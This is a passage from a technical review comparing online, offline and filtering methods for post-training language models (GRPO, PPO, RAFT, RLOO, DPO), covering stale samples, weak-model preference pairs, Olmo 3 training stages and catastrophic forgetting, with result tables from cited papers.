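*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that as samples age, a few of the probability ratios that GRPO uses as weights become very large and dominate the update. The paper measures this with the effective sample size, usually defined as $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$. Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If seven have a weight of 0.2 and one has a weight of 5, it falls to 1.6, so the model learns mostly from one response.

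One method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses a baseline that reduces noise. Training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old. DPO's loss contains no ratio to the policy that generated the data, so it avoids the noise that such a ratio can add when responses are old.

Other corrections also extend the usable range:

- *GAC* (2026) reports 53.7% average accuracy for Qwen3-8B with a staleness of 16 updates, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. Earlier off-policy methods scored 4 to 5 points lower, and plain GRPO collapsed at a staleness of 32.
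- *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) drops the ratios to the generating policy altogether. Its accuracy with a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the refresh interval grew from 8 to 128 updates.

Some corrections don't fully prevent the loss of accuracy from reusing responses. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for GRPO and two related methods as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. The paper's correction raised accuracy at every level of staleness, but accuracy still fell as updates increased.

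Some methods are designed to train on old samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that one such method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while generating fewer responses, because it could reuse those it already had. A program can check the answers to these tasks. For open-ended preferences, where the reward model is fallible, researchers have tested a much narrower range of staleness. Lanchantin and colleagues' runs worked when responses were refreshed every 5 or 10 updates, and Tang and colleagues found that a little shuffling of the online data did no harm.

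## When have offline and filtering methods matched online training?

Offline methods, which never sample from the current policy, have matched online training mostly when a stronger model supplied the responses or when new responses could add little. Filtering methods have come close more often, especially early in training. But methods such as RAFT also sample from the current policy, and differ from PPO mainly in learning only from the best responses. Similar results from RAFT and PPO therefore suggest that training may not need PPO's loss or negative gradients, but they aren't evidence against sampling from the policy.

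### One round of filtering or several

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with answers. They then collected comparisons of the model's own responses to another 10,000 instructions and trained a reward model on those comparisons. They used the reward model to run PPO and expert iteration, which here means one round of best-of-N fine-tuning on new instructions. They also tried best-of-1024 sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and answers each user's question with the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses.

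The table shows percentage win rates against an older OpenAI model. In the first column, language models simulated the people who labelled the training pairs and judged the results. In the second column, people did both.

| Method | Simulated preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Imitating the preferred response in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
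| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Offline DPO | 46.8 | not run |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

Expert iteration achieved about half of PPO's improvement in simulation and about an eighth of it with human preferences. Best-of-1024 sampling did better, so the reward model could identify good responses, but the policy learned only part of what it needed by imitating them. Best-of-N sampling and expert iteration also used the most computation of the methods compared, because they generated so many candidates.

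Offline DPO tied with PPO in simulation. DPO had favourable data because the preference pairs came from the starting model, so they matched the model at the start of training. The reward model also limited PPO, whose win rate rose with the reward up to a point and then fell. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that offline DPO kept up with online DPO when the online version relied on a weak judge.

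The choice of judge can also make filtering look better than it is. Dubois and colleagues normally used a varied group of simulated annotators and added random errors to their labels. When they switched to a single, more consistent GPT-4 prompt, overoptimization disappeared and best-of-1024 sampling appeared much better than PPO, although PPO was ahead with human preferences.

RAFT repeats this filtering in rounds. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared it with PPO using LLaMA 7B and the HH-RLHF dialogue data. *LMFlow* (2023), which describes a training toolkit that includes RAFT, reports that both methods reached high rewards on this data. The model trained with RAFT wrote longer responses and had better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Neither reward nor perplexity shows which model people would prefer.

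That comparison may have understated RAFT's practical advantage. Dong and colleagues expected a 7-billion-parameter reward model to be more accurate, but they used a 3-billion-parameter one because PPO ran out of memory with the larger model. RAFT can generate, score and train in separate stages, so it could probably have used the larger reward model on the same hardware.

ReST separates these stages too. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), an overview of language model methods, says that ReST substantially improved results on two machine translation benchmarks, according to both automatic metrics and human raters. But improving on the starting model is much easier than matching a well-tuned online run.

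### A win over a weak PPO run

RAFT beat PPO by a wide margin in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024). The study used the same reward model for RAFT, PPO and RLOO, the form of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's outputs to reference summaries or to the dialogue responses that people had preferred.

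| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, two samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With four samples, RAFT led PPO by 6 to 31 points, but PPO was a weak baseline. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's responses averaged only about 16 tokens, compared with 62 for RAFT, and it trailed offline DPO by 30 points. Xu and colleagues had found PPO slightly ahead of DPO on the same kind of data. When Ahmadian and colleagues removed PPO's clipping and made it rely less on the value model's estimates, its win rate with Llama rose from 32.0% to 52.3%, so much of RAFT's lead came from how PPO calculated its updates.

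Comparing RAFT with RLOO is a better test of filtering. RLOO learns from every response it generates, whereas RAFT with four samples per prompt discards three. RLOO beat RAFT in every matched comparison, by an average of 2.4 points with four samples per prompt and 5.2 with two, and it earned higher rewards throughout training. With two samples, RLOO matched or beat RAFT with four.

Filtering doesn't seem to have an advantage when the reward model is weak. Adding random noise to the rewards reduced RAFT's performance much more than RLOO's at the higher noise levels. RAFT depends on picking the right response, so one misleading score can make it imitate a bad response. A strong KL penalty also hurt RAFT more, since the penalty changes which response ranks first. Under that penalty, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the reference model.

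On dialogue with Llama, offline DPO came within about 2 points of the best online result, but on summaries it trailed the best online result by 11 points. For dialogue, the starting model had first been fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the dataset, which may have matched it more closely to DPO's training data. The DPO model also wrote the longest responses, averaging 104 tokens, and GPT-4 may have favoured them for their length.

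### When does the gap open in mathematics?

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, made a stronger case for filtering because they tuned all the methods extensively. They trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling four responses to each and marking them with an answer checker. With RAFT, the models learned to imitate only the correct responses. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three benchmarks.

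| Method | Pushes wrong answers down? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | not reported |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT makes more than one update from each batch of samples, so the later updates use slightly stale responses. RAFT++ corrects for this with PPO's probability ratio and clipping. These changes raised accuracy by 3.8 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama, leaving RAFT++ only 0.2 and 0.8 points behind GRPO. Handling stale samples well therefore mattered more than learning from wrong answers. RAFT with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, probably because a few responses whose probability had changed a lot had too much influence.

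A close result is what one would expect, since negative weights don't change the average update when samples are fresh and plentiful.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed at around iteration 100 and finished behind, so a comparison that stopped at 100 iterations would have favored filtering. The entropy of its predictions had dropped quickly, so it was exploring fewer ways to solve each problem. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept the Llama model's predictions more varied and improved the later results. These findings fit those of Zhu and colleagues, who saw models' outputs become less varied when the models trained only on correct solutions.

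Negative examples can also be harmful if a method uses them badly. In Xiong and colleagues' version of REINFORCE, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1. When all four answers to a problem were wrong, the update made them all less likely without indicating a better one. Removing such problems brought the largest improvement, and the team credits most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to GRPO ignoring them automatically. This explanation seems incomplete, because a version of REINFORCE that subtracts each problem's average reward also gives these problems zero weight, and it didn't improve the reward.

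Filtering works best when good responses are already fairly likely. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that on hard prompts, a filter may need many samples before it accepts one. GRPO learns nothing from groups without a correct answer, so hard prompts limit both methods.

### Imitating a stronger model

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether training on AI preferences improves a model more than training on AI-written answers. Many developers at the time fine-tuned their models on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The improvement from the preference stage could therefore have come from switching to a better source.

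The team trained several base models, including Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned each model on 10% of the prompts and then ran DPO on the rest. Each preference pair contained one response from the stronger teacher model and one from the fine-tuned model. They compared this with fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to all the prompts.

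When models were first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, DPO on GPT-4's preferences could raise win rates by more than 10 points over fine-tuning alone, though Llama 7B improved much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did at least as well for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, DPO added little or nothing. The results with Claude were similar. The model that provided the training preferences also judged the results. This should have favoured DPO, although it might also have favoured models that imitated the judge's style.

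This tie is between two offline methods, since DPO trained on fixed pairs. Sharma and colleagues explain the tie with a simulation of 100 possible responses, in which the teacher's responses ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. They trained one policy on 500,000 responses from the teacher. For the other, they collected 500,000 pairs from the student, labelled them by the true reward, fitted a reward model, and computed the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$. The policy trained on the teacher's responses got a higher reward because the student's pairs contained too few good responses.

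All the pairs in the simulation came from the original student. An online student with new labels could have done better, for the reasons Kim and colleagues give.

Another experiment found little benefit from training a model on its own responses. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data generated with Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama scored 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral scored 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so neither difference is clear. The choice of base model affected scores far more than the source of the data. But every pair included a teacher's response, which would have reduced the difference between the two datasets.

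The team doesn't expect imitation to replace preferences when the feedback comes from people, because people may lack the time or knowledge to write the answer they would choose. GPT-4 can write a good answer as easily as it can judge one, and often more cheaply, because judging requires reading two responses.

### When outside pairs beat a model's own

Outside data are sometimes better than a single batch of the model's own samples. Weaker models can learn more from UltraFeedback's responses than from their own, as Zephyr and Phi-2 did. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with SLiC and found the same ranking after one round, but smaller differences. The advantage of Llama's own pairs fell from 6.3 points with DPO to 2.2 with SLiC, and the advantage of outside pairs for Zephyr fell from 7.1 to 2.5.

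Zephyr's responses were less than half as long as Llama's, an obvious shortcoming that outside data could fix. One round of training on outside pairs raised their average length from 824 to 1,903, while a round on Zephyr's own pairs raised it to only 1,278. Pairs of short responses could teach Zephyr little about writing a full one. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but the longer answers may also have covered more of what the prompt asked for.

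The results for Phi-2 are less convincing because its scores are so low. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, random variation alone could shift each score by roughly 0.8 points. The benchmark compares responses with those of a much stronger model, so a weak model can improve considerably and still lose almost every comparison.

These runs also sampled the "on-policy" pairs once per round and then trained on them offline. A fully online run might have moved past the weak early responses, or it might have stalled if the policy rarely produced good ones. The second round gives some reason for caution, because after one round of training on its own pairs, Phi-2 improved slightly more with outside pairs than with a new batch of its own.

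Ties can also arise when the task leaves little room for online training to help, as with Mode Length, two-word summaries, and imitation of the preferred responses on Chat Arena. They can also arise when the reward model can't learn the target, as with ROUGE-L.

### Learning from two weaker models

Preference training doesn't always require a strong teacher. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, improved a model using preference pairs in which both responses came from models no better than itself. They argue that the difference in quality between the responses can matter more than the quality of either one.

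The experiment started from the supervised version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. For each prompt, a small model wrote the preferred response and an even smaller one wrote the rejected response, with no judge comparing the two. The original Tulu 3 data used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks after DPO.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score after DPO |
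|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | various models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original preference data. The same recipe also matched the original data for OLMo 2, another open model, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. Treating the larger model's response as the better one was a good substitute for using a judge, since GPT-4o also preferred that response in 80.5% of pairs.

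In an earlier test, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback responses from weaker models. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered the model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 64.5.

#### Why a contrast can lead beyond the data

DPO can push a model beyond its training examples, as an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows. The model normally averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The model had learned that more headings were better, and no pair in the fixed data penalized having too many. Online training would at least have shown the overloaded responses to a judge, which could have marked them down.

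Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the weights of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the correct weights, where 1 means perfect alignment. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e,$$

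where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's own errors. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 67% and 60% accurate. Their alignments are then about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the condition holds when $e$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $e$ is usually close to zero. The mistakes that the teachers share largely cancel, and the remaining difference points towards the correct answer.

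Teachers from the same family as the student might share more of its errors, and a language model is far more complicated than a linear classifier. The proof therefore shows that the effect is possible but does not predict its size in practice.

#### Limits of the contrast

The team built 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of different sizes. Scores rose as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The original Tulu 3 data followed the same trend. Better data may have stopped helping, or these benchmarks may have been unable to detect further improvement.

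Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the student worse. Both responses in each pair were much better than what the student usually wrote, and both became less likely during training. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works better when at least one response is close to what the model already writes.

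Geng and colleagues found that cheap off-policy pairs can replace expensive ones, which raises the standard an online method has to beat. But they compared only offline datasets, so their results don't show how much a reward model and fresh samples would have added.

### Offline stages in current training recipes

Some developers use offline preference training to prepare a model for online reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then online training with a modified version of GRPO. In the last stage, an answer checker provides most of the rewards, and a language model judges open-ended responses.

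For its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, the team adopted the approach of Geng and colleagues. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, so none came from the policy being trained. Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 on a set of ten benchmarks, compared with 70.3 for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B was the stronger model, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

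This limits how far Sharma and colleagues' result generalises. Their models had seen few good answers, so imitating GPT-4 was enough. Olmo 3 had already trained on more than two million examples, many with reasoning from strong models, and its team suspects that the new responses were no better than those examples.

The next table shows what each stage added to the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions.

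| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Then online training | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Then DPO and online training | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Offline DPO alone scored 0.8 points higher on average than 1,000 steps of online training. DPO did much better in programming, while online training did much better at following instructions, which its rewards targeted directly. DPO added 2.6 points, online training added 1.8, and using both added 4.0, so the gains were nearly additive. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

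The online result may also reflect a run that ended too soon. When the team extended training of the 32-billion-parameter thinking model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on IFBench, another instruction-following test, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of compute.

DPO gave online training a better starting point. It made the model's predictions less varied overall, yet the model solved more AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, so online training had more successes to reinforce. On OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that the rewards targeted directly, the runs with and without DPO finished at about the same level, but the run that began with DPO stayed ahead on other tests.

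The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model answers without a long chain of reasoning. Most of its measured improvement in conversation came from offline DPO, while most of its improvement in competition mathematics came from the online training that followed. DPO raised its AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7, and online training then lowered it to 59.8. On AIME 2025, DPO raised accuracy from 8.2% to 23.3%, and online training raised it further to 57.9%.

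The choice of rejected responses again mattered. For the Instruct models, the team first tried a better judge and had newer models write the responses, but the resulting pairs were no better than the older data. Most of the responses were good, so the pairs had little contrast. The new data became useful only after the team included responses from weak models and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

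*Olmo 3* notes that most recent reasoning-model projects had skipped preference tuning, and names SmolLM3, another open model from 2025, as an exception. The ablations in *Olmo 3* compare DPO with online training, but the two methods use different data and rewards. A direct test of online preference optimization would train a reward model on the same Qwen pairs used for DPO and use it to label the policy's own responses.

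One reason to combine the stages, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that outside responses can introduce behaviour the model wouldn't reliably produce on its own, while online training corrects what the model does. Compute requirements also favour running DPO before online training. The DPO stage needs one set of responses, which the team trained on once. Online training for the 32-billion-parameter thinking model used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate responses and another 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data.

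## Does training on its own samples preserve a model's other abilities?

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Several researchers have argued that a model forgets less when it trains on its own responses. That would be a reason to prefer online training even when offline training teaches the new task equally well. But most of the evidence comes from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. One of the main experiments includes an offline method that learns from pairs, and none includes offline DPO.

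### Fresh samples or negative examples?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two.

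GRPO improved the model on each new task with almost no loss of its other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy, but only with a loss of older abilities, which was largest in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO samples from the policy and lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, the team added two more methods on the chemistry task.

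| Method | Samples from the policy? | Pushes wrong answers down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Yes | No | Little |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Similar to supervised fine-tuning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Substantial |

1–0 REINFORCE trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses and gives the rest zero weight. It behaved much like GRPO, so the difference in forgetting came from the source of the responses rather than the negative gradient. This fits the earlier result that negative weights don't change the average update when samples come from the current policy.

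SimPO is the closest of these methods to offline DPO, but it has no reference model to limit drift, and both responses in its pairs came from outside the policy. This experiment can't rule out that offline DPO might cause less forgetting on pairs sampled once from the starting model.

### Why on-policy training might change less

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that most tasks have many good solutions and that on-policy training tends to find one near the starting model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a prompt 50% of the time and three correct answers 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. If it samples responses and keeps only the correct ones, the three answers make up 60%, 30% and 10% of what remains. A policy that matches those proportions is always right and has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. A policy that copies a teacher who always gives the rarest correct answer is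 also always right, but its KL divergence from the starting model is 3.0.

The paper proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting point, measured by KL divergence, among those that are always correct. The proof assumes a simpler family of policies than neural networks provide.

They then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting, using a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many perfect solutions. Forgetting meant getting worse at recognising clothes. The best predictor was the KL divergence on the new task,

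$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings, while measures of how much the weights changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The proof concerns the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit task, at 93%.

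If KL divergence from the starting model determines how much a model forgets, well-chosen offline data should also limit forgetting. In the digit task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to be correct while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

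### Keeping old knowledge in a separate mode

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks were instruction following, the general-knowledge questions in MMLU, and Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number. The supervised models learned from correct responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means the model improved on the other tasks.

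| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

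Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare responses within a group, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

The explanation starts from the fact that reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, which one might expect to cause more forgetting than imitation. It did cause more in a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve. By the time the policy had learned the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under imitation.

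The result reversed when the policy had separate peaks for old and new behaviour. Reinforcement learning moved the new peak to its target and left the old one largely intact, while imitation took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar two-peak model, the imitation loss is lowest when the old peak has no weight if the data contain only the new task. Reinforcement learning also began to forget in the simulation when the new peak started far from its target.

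In the simulation, old and new behaviours compete for probability within one distribution. But a language model's chemistry answers and computer programs are responses to different prompts, so making one more likely doesn't directly make the other less likely. Training on one can interfere with the other only through shared parameters, which the simulation doesn't represent.

#### Samples from each epoch are fresh enough

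To test how fresh the responses must be, Chen and colleagues also tried a version of supervised fine-tuning in which the model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts and trained on the correct ones. On Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this matched or beat training on the larger model's responses and caused little or no forgetting. Refreshing the responses occasionally therefore seems to preserve other abilities, and it also captures most of the gain on the trained task.

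Training on responses sampled only once, from the starting model, didn't preserve its other abilities. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model. This is hard to reconcile with the argument in *RL's Razor*, because the starting model's own correct responses are samples from the perfect policy closest to it. A likely reason is that the team sampled only five responses per prompt, and a model that trains repeatedly on so few examples can memorise them instead of learning the distribution they came from.

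### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Later results cast doubt on KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across their models, methods and tasks. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU with its own initial responses, its KL divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it trained on the larger model's responses, its KL divergence was higher, at 9.2, but it lost less, 11.9 points. GRPO still had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting on every task.

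*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each combination of model and task had only six runs.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, despite a larger KL divergence. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the chemistry task, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning. But they measured KL divergence on the older tasks, while the proposed law concerns divergence on the new task. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the supervised model, so it may have restored abilities that supervised fine-tuning had damaged.

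A mismatch between the training text and the model's own predictions may explain forgetting better. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model puts most of its probability on a different token. Leaving those tokens out of supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated forgetting. A model rarely samples tokens to which it assigns very low probability, so its own responses contain few of them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B likewise caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, whose style is closer to Qwen3-32B's.

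### Retuning the supervised baseline

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poor training settings. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments, then lowered the learning rate and batch size for supervised fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the change on other tasks, both in percentage points.

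| Model and task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the claim that off-policy data cause forgetting. Training on the same kind of outside demonstrations lowered the model's scores on other abilities by 33 points with one pair of settings and not at all with another. GRPO still preserved more of the smaller model's other abilities, even though the table shows only one GRPO configuration per task.

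Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate in supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's responses. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even with more passes. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, from 128 to 16 in the first row, which gives eight times as many updates per pass. They left out Countdown because the released demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. The missing reasoning may help explain why supervised training on Countdown reduced Llama's AlpacaEval score from 41.6 to zero, while the score after GRPO was 42.0.

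Poor tuning is a less obvious explanation for the results in *RL's Razor*, whose settings included similarly low learning rates and small batches. But on the same chemistry dataset, Joshi and colleagues' supervised run gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 on other tasks. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and a wider set of tests, and they didn't repeat the comparison with GRPO on this dataset.

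On-policy training kept an advantage on bar exam questions. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes a response and learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has seen a demonstration. When they allowed scores on other tasks to fall by at most 3 points, self-distillation raised the bar exam score by 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning raised it by 7.3. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although both methods caused severe forgetting when the rate was high enough. It took about 1.9 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning.

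Scores fell most on tests that require free-form writing. At the highest learning rate, they fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be difficulty expressing it.

### Online preference training can forget too

Most of these experiments rewarded correct answers. Preference training usually relies on a learned reward model, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that this kind of training can damage other abilities even when every response is newly sampled from the model being trained. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO on chat prompts, mathematics problems, or both. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

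| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone cut the Math500 score by 12 points. When it followed mathematics training, it erased the earlier 11-point gain and left the model well below its starting score. Fresh samples keep the training data close to the current policy, but they don't prevent training against a reward model from steadily moving that policy away from careful mathematics. The weak KL penalty in chat training may also have contributed to the decline.

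Mathematics training after chat training did no such harm. Both chat scores rose, which the team attributes to mathematics and programming questions in the chat benchmarks. But online training lowered Olmo 3.1 Instruct's AlpacaEval score. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together preserved nearly all the gain in mathematics, so including prompts for an ability seems to preserve it more reliably than using fresh samples alone.

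The experiment did not include an offline DPO run for comparison. Offline DPO on the same chat prompts might have reduced the model's mathematics performance more, or it might have reduced it less because the model's chat behaviour would have changed less.

### Losing variety

A model can keep its scores on other tasks and still give less varied responses. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning did, but reduced output variety.

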